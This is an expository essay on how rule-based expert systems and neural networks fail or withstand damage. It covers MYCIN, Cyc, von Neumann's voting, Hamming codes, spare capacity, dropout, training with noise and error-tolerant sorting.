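Expert systems apply a specialist's rules to a narrow field. In the 1980s, their builders used "brittle" mainly to describe failures in undamaged systems. McCarthy defined brittle programs as difficult to extend beyond their intended scope and usually unable to recognize their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis.

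MYCIN asked the user about the patient's symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria. A rule fired when its conditions matched the stored facts. McCarthy reports that, used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases.

MYCIN failed in two ways outside its intended use. If a user entered a bacterium that was not in its knowledge base, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response." The user could see that this answer was useless. If a user reported cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended.

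MYCIN's cholera answer followed its rules as written. The program recommended treatments without predicting their effects. The doctors who supplied its rules had considered those effects, but only their recommendations went into the program, so MYCIN had no information about effects to draw on when a case called for different reasoning. McCarthy did not think this ruled out its use, because a physician would know to treat the loss of fluid, and he suspected that some of the worry about MYCIN came from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

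Panton and colleagues retell two examples of brittleness that they credit to Lenat and Guha. In one, a user enters a 1969 Chevrolet as the patient in a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The user reports reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. In the other, a program approves a car loan for an applicant who claims to be 18 years old and to have spent twenty years in the same job.

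Exact matching can be both too strict and too lenient, because the program compares only the words. A misspelt "beak" fails to match when it should. In the Chevrolet example, "body" and "trunk" match when they should not, because each word applies to both people and cars.

Engineers would call the measles diagnosis, the loan and the cholera advice silent errors. They are harder to notice than a crash, and a user without the relevant knowledge has no reason to doubt them. "Brittle" is therefore an incomplete description of how symbolic systems fail, because it suggests a visible break. The examples are also hand-picked, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they were in the cases that expert systems actually handled.

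### Holland's competing rules

John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, tried to overcome brittleness without giving up rules. His classifier systems contain a population of if-then rules that compete to act. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work, explains that a rule gains strength when its predictions lead to rewards and passes part of the gain to the earlier rules that led to its use. Rules that lead to bad results lose strength. A genetic algorithm creates new rules by copying and recombining successful ones.

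Over time the system builds a default hierarchy, in which general rules cover most cases and specific ones handle exceptions. In the toy task, it might add a more general rule, "if it has feathers, it is a bird," beneath the three-condition rule. When the fact about the sparrow's beak disappears, the three-condition rule no longer fires, but the general rule still gives the right answer. The general rule also helps with an unfamiliar animal that matches no specific rule.

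Holland called this competition "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty," in a passage the retrospective quotes. *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, by Bull and Kovacs, opens with a similar claim from a 1986 book by Holland and his co-authors, that such systems can perform and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems. If this is right, brittleness comes from requiring one particular rule to match, and a rule-based system can avoid some of it by keeping alternative rules. But Holland's argument was about new situations. After damage, falling back on a general rule helps only if a suitable one survives. *Adaptive Computation* reports that other methods of learning from rewards have since become more popular for practical problems.

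### Cyc and the missing common sense

Douglas Lenat proposed a different remedy, which was to give programs general knowledge. He and his colleagues argued in 1985 that people fall back on general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out, and that expert systems have none. In 1984 he had begun the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, to supply this knowledge. The plan was to write down the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

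Lenat and colleagues explained how Cyc would help with the rule that a patient who answers yes to "Do you have x?" has x. The rule has exceptions that its author may not have thought to list. Cyc would first prompt the author to link the interview question to "querying," a kind of communicating that is already in the knowledge base. The knowledge base records what communication requires, including that the listener understands the speaker and that the speaker wants to convey the message. The exchange also depends on accurate remembering. Negating each requirement gives a way the rule can fail: the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to tell the truth, or misremembered. Cyc would thus derive exceptions that the author would otherwise discover through mistaken diagnoses.

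General facts would also block the two absurd answers. Panton and colleagues' examples of common sense include the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases, which rules out measles in a Chevrolet. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported a working prototype that looked for similar contradictions in databases, such as employees hired before they were born. By then the project had taken a person-century of work, and its staff had entered about a million general statements by hand.

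Lenat intended people to enter knowledge by hand only at the start. By the mid-1990s, Cyc was supposed to have enough knowledge to begin learning much of the rest by reading. Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success, but by 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years. But people were still entering knowledge long afterwards. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, put the total at tens of millions of hand-written facts and rules, produced over four decades with 2,000 person-years of work.

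Critics now describe the Cyc project as a failure. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts its cost at $200 million and finds no evidence of general intelligence. He says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made this problem worse. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post that quotes Liu's essay, includes his charge that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) is more cautious, saying that researchers still haven't settled how far a system can get without Cyc's kind of everyday knowledge. It also notes great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including machine translation, speech understanding, and spelling and grammar correction. Much of that progress came from machine learning, which Lenat had expected to stall without a hand-built foundation. His claim that hand-coded common sense had to come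 first looks wrong, at least for those tasks.

Cyc's history is weaker evidence on whether broad knowledge cures brittleness. People entered knowledge into Cyc by hand for forty years without producing a system known to be free of brittleness, but outsiders could see too little of it to judge how much that knowledge helped. Even a complete version would have dealt only with unforeseen cases and mistaken inputs. Damage or changes to the computer's memory could still make it fail, because a program has to follow the right pointers to find the facts stored there.

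## The case that damage resistance belongs to the hardware, not the architecture

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the computers of 1988 were fragile but denied that this counted against symbolic theories of mind. A symbolic program is an abstract series of steps that many different machines can carry out. If one machine stops when a single part fails and another running the same program keeps going, the difference is in the machines.

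The complaint against symbolic systems drew on how brains handle noise and damage. A brain has to work despite the spontaneous activity of its neurons, and moderate damage usually degrades its performance gradually. Damage to the temporal cortex, which researchers thought stored memories, does not erase particular facts. A conventional computer, by contrast, makes its crucial decisions in a few places and stores each item at its own address.

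Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested testing complaints of this kind by asking whether the same thing is true of the circuits of an ordinary computer of the time, such as the VAX. Connectionists had argued, for example, that the brain must work in parallel because neurons are too slow to run a long series of steps in the time people take to recognize a word. But a VAX has electrical activity almost everywhere at once even while it runs a program one step at a time, so parallel activity in the parts is compatible with a step-by-step program. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought resistance to physical damage was so obviously a matter of implementation that it should hardly come up in discussions of cognition.

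Their own proposal concerned registers, the places where a computer keeps its symbols. A symbolic theory doesn't require a register to occupy a single spot. Optical storage, chemical storage or neural networks could spread a register's contents over physical space. In a hologram, for instance, each part of the plate records the whole image, so half a plate still gives a complete but less sharp picture.

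They added that old ferrite-core memories already spread their contents, but the proposal misses that spreading a symbol out protects it only if the storage is also redundant. Those memories kept each bit in its own magnetic ring and typically put the bits of one number on different planes. A broken ring still lost its bit, because no other ring recorded it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to networks. A unit may be only a mathematical object, and any number of them could share one small piece of brain tissue, where a single injury would destroy them all. So distributing information over units protects a network only if the units are also physically spread out. Even then, the network might survive damage to one region but not a disturbance that is local in some other physical respect. Guest and colleagues' scaling experiments support the general warning, since performance dropped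 abruptly when every weight shrank by the same proportion.

### Three copies and a vote

The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out how redundancy could protect a logical machine. He presented the work in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His basic method is to run three copies of the machine on the same input and accept the answer that at least two give.

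Suppose each copy gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or if all three are:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.01$, the result is 0.000298, or about one error in 3,400 runs instead of one in 100. The copies could be three computers that each hold the three-condition bird rule. The rule is as strict as before, but a fault in one computer no longer changes the answer.

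As von Neumann stated, the formula holds only if the copies fail independently and all give the same answer when nothing has failed. A power surge that hits all three computers breaks the first condition, so the vote gives no protection.

It also assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the error rate becomes

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

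With $p$ still at 0.01, a voter that errs once in 1,000 votes gives an error rate of 0.0013. A voter as unreliable as the copies gives 0.0103, which is slightly worse than using one copy and no vote. The answer can't be more reliable than the component that delivers it.

Errors build up in a long computation unless redundant copies vote on the intermediate results. Von Neumann found that repeated voting can hold errors down only if each component fails less than one time in six. If components fail 8 percent of the time, the output's error rate settles at about 10 percent. If they fail one time in six or more, it approaches 50 percent, which is no better than chance. His general construction for protecting any circuit was stricter, requiring a failure rate below 0.73 percent. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the circuit's longest chain, so a ten-step chain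 multiplied them by about 59,000, which he called impractical.

His better method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires, so that no single wire matters. A bundle might count as "yes" if at least 80 percent of its wires are active, as "no" if at most 20 percent are, and as a malfunction in between. Other components regularly correct errors in the bundles by taking majority votes among randomly chosen groups of three wires. If 20 percent of the wires are wrong, one round of voting reduces the share to about 10 percent and a second round to about 3 percent, provided the voting components themselves work. If the components are reliable enough, the designer can make the risk of a malfunction as small as desired by using larger bundles.

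Multiplexing is the best support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's position. A bundle resembles the 100-cue network, because the result in both depends on whether many small contributions add up to more than a threshold. But a machine built from these bundles can compute any logical function, including the strict bird rule. A symbolic program can therefore run on distributed hardware without any change to its rules.

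The scheme was less successful as a theory of the brain. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neural network pioneer Warren McCulloch recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume neurons better than he could expect in real brains. This matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn because they were defending a theory of human minds, and the possibility of a reliable symbolic machine does not show that brains contain one.

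With voting, performance also falls more suddenly than in the graceful degradation connectionists describe. With 101 copies and a perfect voter, the answer is wrong about 2 percent of the time when each copy fails with probability 0.4, and about 98 percent of the time when each fails with probability 0.6. Adding copies lets the system withstand more damage but makes its collapse more sudden. Redundancy can therefore make a system resistant to damage without making it degrade gracefully.

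### Error-correcting memory

Copies also decay while nobody is using them. Von Neumann considered a memory element that must renew its bit every cycle, with a small probability of error each time. If that probability is 1 percent, the bit has only a 57 percent chance of being right after 100 cycles. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) concluded more generally that a computer made of unreliable parts must actively maintain whatever it stores.

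Richard Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) describes a way to correct errors with much less redundancy than keeping three copies. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, two computers with 8,900 relays between them suffered two or three relay failures a day. The machines could detect these failures, but detection often halted the computation, and nobody was there at night or at weekends to restart it. In his 1995 lecture *Error Correcting Codes*, Hamming recalled asking why a machine that could detect an error could not also locate it. A bit has only two values, so once the machine has located the wrong bit, it can correct the error by flipping that bit.

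His code for four bits of information adds three check bits. The information goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check covers four positions, and the machine sets its check bit so that those positions contain an even number of 1s. The number 12, which is 1100 in binary, becomes 0111100. Hamming's example then flips the fifth bit, which gives 0111000. The machine repeats the checks:

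| Check | Positions covered | Bits found there | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | Passes |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Fails |

Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the error. This works because every position belongs to a different combination of checks. The machine flips the fifth bit back and recovers 12.

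This code cannot correct two flipped bits. If the third and fifth bits of the code for 12 both flip, the failed checks point to position 6, so the machine flips that bit too and produces the code for 2. Hamming added an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even, which lets the machine detect a double error but not correct it. The proportion of extra bits shrinks as the stored items get longer. For 64 bits of information, the code needs eight extra bits, an increase of one eighth, while two extra copies would triple the storage. Computers that need reliable memory still use codes of this type.

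Such a memory restores the bird rule's damaged pointer before the program reads it, which prevents the endless loop described earlier. The program still depends on exact addresses, and its rules are unchanged. The memory does not protect against errors that occur during a calculation, so the processor needs its own protection, such as voting.

### Networks that run on ordinary computers

If damage resistance depends on the hardware, a neural network can lose it by running on the wrong hardware. This applies to most networks today, because they run as conventional programs.

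Suppose the program that runs the 100-cue network stores the address of the first weight and finds the others by counting from there. If one bit of that address flips, the program can read 100 unrelated numbers as weights, which can change the answer for every animal.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, studied faults at this level in six language models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion weights. They flipped bits in the registers that a graphics processor's instructions use while the model runs, rather than in the stored weights. They ran each model 4,000 times with between one and eight flips per run. Abnormal outcomes, which included crashes as well as wrong text, became more frequent as the number of flips rose. Crashes come from the program and the machine that run the network, because in the network's mathematics a damaged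 weight only gives a different number.

Software faults can do similar harm without any hardware damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of its language model Claude in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 16 percent of requests to one version of the model in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic attributed the decline to these bugs alone. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

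These cases support Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that a network doesn't resist damage just because its design distributes representations across many units. But their requirement that the units be physically spread out is too strict. The units only need to fail separately. Scattered bit flips hit one weight at a time even if all the weights are on one chip, so a simulated network can still tolerate some of them. The hardware determines which weights fail together, but damage resistance also depends on the network's weights, which determine how much each failure matters.

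### Chater and Oaksford's counter-reply

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) agreed that connectionism is a theory of how the brain implements cognition, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that psychologists can understand the mind without knowing how the brain implements it, just as a programmer can understand a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, without knowing what machine will run it. Chater and Oaksford called this assumption autonomy.

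Chater and Oaksford argued that spreading symbols over physical space misses the distinctive feature of networks, which is that they give similar patterns to things with similar meanings. When damage is too severe for a network to recover the original item, it therefore tends to select a related one. If the patterns are arbitrary, spreading them out is like storing the same information in many places. The system works until it can no longer recover the original, and then it fails completely.

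Like a Hopfield network, Hamming's code moves a damaged pattern to the nearest valid one, but it measures nearness only by the number of differing bits. Suppose 12 stands for "sparrow" and 2 for "teapot". The double flip described above would turn "sparrow" into "teapot". A network with similar patterns for similar birds would be more likely to output "finch".

This matters for psychology because brain damage can produce systematic errors. People with deep dyslexia, for example, may misread a word as a related one. A symbolic theory that posits three copies of everything could explain why a damaged brain keeps working, but not why it makes these particular mistakes. If an engineer gave related symbols similar bit patterns, the symbolic system would make more sensible errors. But anyone explaining those errors would have to refer to how the symbols were stored, which autonomy rules out.

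Chater and Oaksford also complained that Fodor and Pylyshyn had shown only what was possible in principle. If fast, damage-tolerant and noise-tolerant machines for symbolic programs were possible, they wrote, "they cannot be obvious, or we would be running PROLOG on them!" This argument is somewhat persuasive about all these properties together, but weak about damage tolerance alone. Hamming's error-correcting code was 40 years old by then, and Prolog programs run unchanged on computers with error-correcting memory.

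The core of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument holds for physical damage. Von Neumann and Hamming showed how symbolic systems can withstand failing parts, so the fragility of one conventional computer is poor evidence against symbolic architectures in general. But even if hardware can provide damage resistance, it does not follow that psychologists can ignore it, because the way symbols are stored affects which errors appear once the protection fails.

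### Imperfect matches

Voting among copies and error-correcting memory do not help when the machine is intact but the input does not quite fit the rules. If an observer reports "no beak" for a sparrow, three copies of the bird rule will all vote to reject the sparrow, and error-correcting memory will preserve the mistaken report. Both methods restore what the system would have done without a hardware fault, which in this case is wrong.

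Fodor and Pylyshyn had a separate reply for such cases. They pointed out that when a rule's conditions are only partly met, a symbolic system could still activate the rule in proportion to how close the match is. Practical expert systems already used probabilities to choose which rule to apply. A symbolic system could also fall back on general problem-solving methods. They cited Newell's hierarchy of "weak methods", which need little specialist knowledge, and "universal subgoaling", in which a program that gets stuck makes the obstacle its next problem to solve.

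Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that existing symbolic models might be too unsophisticated to cope with cases their limited methods didn't cover. But they saw no reason in principle why improved models should fail, and they thought networks were no better. They cited a 1986 network by McClelland and Kawamoto that assigned roles to the parts of a sentence and, they said, failed quite unnaturally when it received incomplete information.

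Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that the result of a partial match might depend on how the rule system was implemented. Chater and Oaksford thought this conceded the argument, because if the implementation helps decide which rule fires, psychologists cannot ignore it. Writing the probabilities into the symbolic system would avoid this problem, but Chater and Oaksford doubted this would be practical, because the standard methods could demand too much computation. A network that maps one pattern to another needs no separate mechanism for partial matches. Each part of its output depends on the whole input, so a slightly distorted input gives a slightly distorted output, and a blend of two familiar inputs gives a blend of their outputs.

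The hardware argument therefore fails for imperfect matches, because a symbolic system can handle them only if its matching procedure or its rules change. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that nothing forbids such a change, and Holland's competing general and specific rules were one attempt at it. But the change makes a symbolic system more like a neural network. If the bird rule fires when any two of its three conditions hold, it is a threshold unit with three equal weights and a threshold of 2. Like the 100-cue network, it tolerates a missing beak because it can reach its threshold without every cue.

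## The case that networks tolerate faults only when given spare capacity

Researchers who study fault tolerance argue that any system can withstand damage only to the extent that it has more parts than its task needs, and that this applies to both neural networks and the two-out-of-three bird rule. They add that training a network only for accuracy doesn't make it use its extra parts to protect against damage.

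El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) argue in *When Neurons Fail* that if a network gives the same results after losing some units, its designer could have left those units out. A network with the fewest units needed to reach the required accuracy therefore can't lose any without falling below it. Real networks usually survive some losses because they have more units than this minimum. Their designers don't know the minimum, since it depends on the exact function the network should compute, and they have only a finite set of examples of that function.

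The argument risks being circular, since one could call any unit "spare" if its loss does no harm. It also relies on a strict standard that counts a network as failing once its error exceeds a set limit. A minimal network that loses one unit may exceed the limit only slightly, which connectionists would call graceful degradation. Researchers can test the argument only if they measure the spare capacity first and then predict how much damage the network can tolerate.

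By the early 1990s, many researchers doubted that neural networks are naturally robust. Bolt (1992) asked whether they are inherently fault tolerant in the subtitle of a University of York thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*. Segee and Carter (1994) concluded that they are not in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, which examined multilayer perceptrons, where signals pass forward through layers of units, and networks of Gaussian units, each of which responds to one region of the possible inputs. Piuri (2001) reached the same conclusion about layered networks in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*. Zwolinski and co-authors (2015), studying whether neural computing could make unreliable hardware reliable, linked fault tolerance to the spare capacity a network has when its problem is simpler than the network could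 handle.

### Cutting links at random

Biswas and Venkatesh point out that the "folk theorem" that networks withstand damage is false in general. Some networks have "grandmother cells", single units that each represent one thing, and damage to a critical one makes the network fail. They therefore examined the belief in a network where it was most likely to hold, a Hopfield-type memory that spreads every pattern over all its links. In their model, each link independently survives damage with probability $k$.

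They calculated how many random patterns such a network can hold. It holds a pattern if, given a cue in which a fraction $\rho$ of the units are wrong, it corrects every error in a single round of updates. For $n$ units, the capacity is

$$C = \frac{(1-2\rho)^2\,kn}{2\ln(kn^2)}.$$

A very large network that stores fewer than $C$ patterns almost certainly recovers all of them. With more than $C$, it almost certainly fails on at least one. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units, but it gives a rough idea of the effect in a network of 10,000 units when 10 percent of the cue is wrong:

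| Share of links that survive | Links per unit | Patterns the network can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 174 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 90 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 |

As links are removed, capacity falls almost in proportion to the number left. It collapses only when the links per unit drop to the order of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of units, or about nine links per unit in a network of 10,000. Biswas and Venkatesh took this to confirm the folk theorem for this kind of network.

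The same formula supports the spare-capacity view. A network that stores 20 patterns can lose 90 percent of its links and still recover all of them. One that stores 170 can lose only about 2 percent before it falls short of the standard. Both networks have the same units, links and storage rule, and differ only in how much of their capacity is in use.

How much a damaged network can hold also depends on what it stores. If every link between the two halves of a 10,000-unit network is cut, the network can hold only about 90 arbitrary patterns. But each half then works as a separate memory that can hold about 90 half-patterns, and any first half can be paired with any second half. If the patterns to be stored are all the possible pairings, the network can hold about 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, far more than the 174 arbitrary patterns it could hold when intact. *Fault tolerance of neural associative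 memories*, an early study of Hopfield-type hardware, likewise found that tolerance was very sensitive to the information stored and the kind of fault assumed.

### How one unit's error grows

Cutting a link removes a contribution, but a faulty unit can also send a wrong signal. Clay and Sequin (1991) found in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs* that a failed hidden unit can do much more harm than the loss of its contribution.

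Suppose a hidden unit sends +1 or −1, and a designer protects it by replacing it with $r$ copies, each with $1/r$ of its outgoing weight. If one copy goes silent, the strength of the total signal falls from 1 to $1 - 1/r$. If the copy instead sticks at the wrong value, it also cancels a working copy, and the strength falls to $1 - 2/r$. That leaves no signal with two copies, but with three it leaves a third of the normal signal with the right sign, as in a majority vote. But if the next unit needs 90 percent of the normal signal, the designer has to make 20 copies.

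El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived a general limit of this sort for networks that receive no further training after the damage. Their simplest case is a network with one layer of hidden units, whose output is a weighted sum of the units' signals. Each signal lies between 0 and 1, so losing a unit changes the output by at most the size of that unit's weight. If the largest weight is $w_{\max}$, losing $f$ units changes the output by at most $f\,w_{\max}$. Suppose the task permits an error of $\varepsilon$ and the undamaged network's error is never more than $\varepsilon'$. The network then stays within the limit if

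$$f\,w_{\max} \leq \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

With a permitted error of 0.10 and an existing error of 0.04, the network can lose any six units if its largest weight is 0.01, but it can't safely lose even one if its largest weight is 0.1. The spare capacity here is the gap between the accuracy the network has and the accuracy it needs, which a designer can estimate before anything breaks. By the same arithmetic, the 100-cue network could lose 50 weights and still recognize a bird that shows every cue.

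In a deeper network, an error passes through more layers before it reaches the output. Suppose a unit's signal is wrong by $e$:

1. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the signal by a weight of at most $w$, so its total input is wrong by at most $we$.
2. The unit converts its total input into an output using its activation function, which is a curve. If the steepest slope of the curve is $K$, the output is wrong by at most $Kwe$.
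3. All $N$ units in the layer may be wrong by this much, and the layer after it adds up their errors.

Each layer in between therefore multiplies the largest possible error by $KNw$. If there are $h$ such layers, and the weights into the final output are at most $w_{\text{out}}$, then

$$\text{error at the output} \leq e\,w_{\text{out}}\,(KNw)^h.$$

The common S-shaped activation function, the sigmoid, has a steepest slope of ¼. With 100 units per layer, output weights of 0.01 and a failed unit whose signal is wrong by 1, the limits are:

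| Layers between the failed unit and the output | Slope ¼, weights 0.02 | Slope ¼, weights 0.1 | Slope ½, weights 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.250 |

In the first column of limits, each layer halves the error. In the last, each layer multiplies it by five, so a single failure two layers back can change the output by a quarter of its full range.

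These are worst cases, in which every weight has the maximum size and all the errors push in the same direction. Positive and negative errors usually partly cancel, so random damage normally does less harm than the formula allows. The formula needs only the network's layout and weights, whereas testing every way of losing five units out of 100 would take about 75 million trials for each input.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that no network can tolerate even one failed unit if that unit can send a signal of any size. They therefore assume that signals have a maximum size, as they do in biological synapses. Numbers in a computer also have a maximum, but it can be so large that a single flipped bit produces a value that outweighs every other contribution.

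Both ways of lowering the limit can require more units. With smaller weights, a network needs more units to reach the same total. With a flatter activation function, each unit distinguishes less sharply between inputs, so the network may need more units and take longer to train. A larger network may also need more training data to avoid overfitting, which means fitting its examples too closely to do well on new cases. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that the same slack can instead be used to save time, by letting a unit ignore a few slow neighbours, or to save memory, by storing numbers less precisely on a chip. Slack used for speed or memory is then no longer available for tolerating failures.

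### Training a network to use its spare units

Spare units protect a network from faults only if training uses them without making the network depend on each one. Judd and Munro's 1992 paper, *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, separated the effect of training from the effect of size. The networks had eight inputs, 30 hidden units and eight outputs. One input was active at a time, and the network had to activate the matching output. Three on-off units are enough to distinguish eight cases, so each network had far more hidden units than it needed.

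Judd and Munro trained four such networks. In one, the hidden units always worked. In the other three, each hidden unit misfired, reversing the sign of its signal, with a probability of 5, 10 or 30 percent. They tested all four at many rates of misfiring, with 1,000 random inputs at each rate. Networks that had trained with more misfiring gave more correct answers when their units misfired. Since all four were the same size, the difference came from training. The result agreed with an earlier claim by Sequin and Clay that training with faults makes networks more robust.

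The networks tolerate misfires for the same reason that Hamming's code can correct errors. Each input produces its own pattern across the 30 hidden units. If two patterns differ in nine units, then after any four misfires the damaged pattern is still closer to the original than to the other one. Judd and Munro measured these distances in networks with 16 inputs and found that they grew as misfiring during training became more frequent, until the probability of a misfire approached one half. Ordinary training had therefore not spread the patterns as far apart as it could have. At misfiring rates between 5 and 15 percent, the networks also reliably learned faster than with no misfiring.

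In another experiment, the network had to distinguish four inputs using six hidden units in two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group could misfire. The network learned to store one bit in each group, with a copy in each of the three units. A single layer of weights can't decode this arrangement, so the network learned it only after Judd and Munro added two units that never failed. Like von Neumann's voting machines, the network still needed a reliable part to read the copies.

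Segee and Carter reported that intermittent random faults during training could greatly improve fault tolerance. *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that adding a little random noise to the weights and thresholds during training helped under certain circumstances. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, used an algorithm that deletes units that don't improve tolerance and adds units that do.

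### Dropout and weight noise

Dropout, the best-known descendant of these methods, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Its main purpose is to prevent overfitting, but it also makes a network less dependent on any one unit.

A small example shows how. Suppose 100 cues always occur together and the output should be 1 whenever they do. A network could give one cue a weight of 1 and ignore the rest, or it could give each cue a weight of 0.01. Both versions are perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone provides no reason to prefer the second. Now suppose dropout silences each cue half the time and doubles the cues that remain, which keeps the average output at 1. The average squared error is then the sum of the squared weights,

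$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i^2,$$

which is 1 for the first version and 0.01 for the second. Training that reduces this error will spread the weight over many cues. Connectionists had assumed that trained networks would have this even spread, and dropout rewards it directly.

Noise in the weights has become a practical concern because of analog chips, which could run networks on less energy than digital ones. These chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory device, which they can't set or maintain exactly. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to tolerate this noise in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026). One adds fresh random noise to the weights at each training step, calculates the update for the noisy weights, and applies it to the original weights. The other, sharpness-aware minimization, replaces the random noise with a small shift in the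 direction that increases the network's error fastest. Both steer training towards weights that still work well when changed slightly.

Their main tests used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They set the noise in proportion to the largest weight in each group, so a network could not escape it simply by making all its weights bigger. Each result is an average over three trained networks and, where there was noise, ten samples of it. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the network classified correctly:

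| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise of 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Random noise of 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Sharpness-aware, shift of 0.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 52.9 |

At the highest noise level, the ordinary network still classified nearly half the pictures correctly, compared with 1 percent for guessing. Training with noise of 0.08 raised accuracy at that level by 14 percentage points without adding any weights, but lowered it by about 2 points when there was no noise.

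Jacobson and colleagues found that training with more noise than expected in use worked better than the usual practice of training with the expected amount. When the noise in use was 0.07, training at 0.08 gave 61.4 percent accuracy and training at 0.07 gave 59.4 percent. The benefit was negligible at the lowest noise level, where training at 0.05 and at 0.02 gave almost identical results. Starting with no noise and increasing it during training helped further, raising accuracy at the highest noise level to 65.3 percent.

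They also followed an ordinary network through training. Its accuracy without noise kept rising until training converged, but its accuracy with noise of 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. The later stages of training for accuracy alone therefore removed some of the tolerance the network already had.

Sharpness-aware training improved accuracy even without noise, which complicates the idea that robustness always reduces accuracy. However, it needed more computation, because each step computes the gradient twice, and it did less well than training with random noise when the noise was strong. Simulations of two kinds of analog memory showed the same pattern. Sharpness-aware training did best on the less noisy kind, while on the noisier kind, training with gradually increasing random noise raised accuracy to 74.3 percent, from 65.6 percent with ordinary training.

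All these tests used random noise, so they provide little evidence about damage deliberately chosen to do the most harm. In *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, Wu, Wang and Grama prove that learning to withstand random faults is equivalent to an ordinary learning problem, but they need a separate analysis for adversarial faults.

### Sorting cards with unreliable comparisons

If redundancy protects networks, it should also protect conventional programs. Ackley tested this in *Beyond efficiency* (2013) with three standard sorting algorithms. Each had to sort a shuffled deck of 52 cards, using a separate component to compare two cards at a time. The component gave a random answer in 10 percent of comparisons. Ackley scored each result by adding up every card's distance from its proper place. A perfectly sorted deck scores 0, a completely reversed one 1,352, and a random shuffle about 900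 on average.

Quicksort and merge sort are the efficient methods. Quicksort picks one card, puts the lower cards on one side of it and the higher cards on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. Merge sort builds sorted piles and merges them. Bubble sort, which programmers usually regard as a bad method, goes through the deck repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order. Ackley's laptop quicksorted a billion items in under ten minutes, while a bubble sort of the same list would have taken years.

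However, bubble sort left the smallest errors on average over 1,000 shuffled decks. Ackley says this is because it repeats comparisons, which repairs many mistakes, and moves cards only one place at a time, which limits the damage from the rest.

Suppose the cards are numbered 1 to 52, and quicksort's first split should separate 1–26 from 27–52. One wrong comparison sends card 3 to the upper side. Quicksort never compares the two sides again, so even if it makes no more mistakes, card 3 ends up in position 26, 23 places too high. The 23 cards from 4 to 26 are each one place too low, for a total error of 46. In bubble sort, one wrong comparison swaps two neighbouring cards that were already in order, for a total error of 2, and the next pass will probably swap them back.

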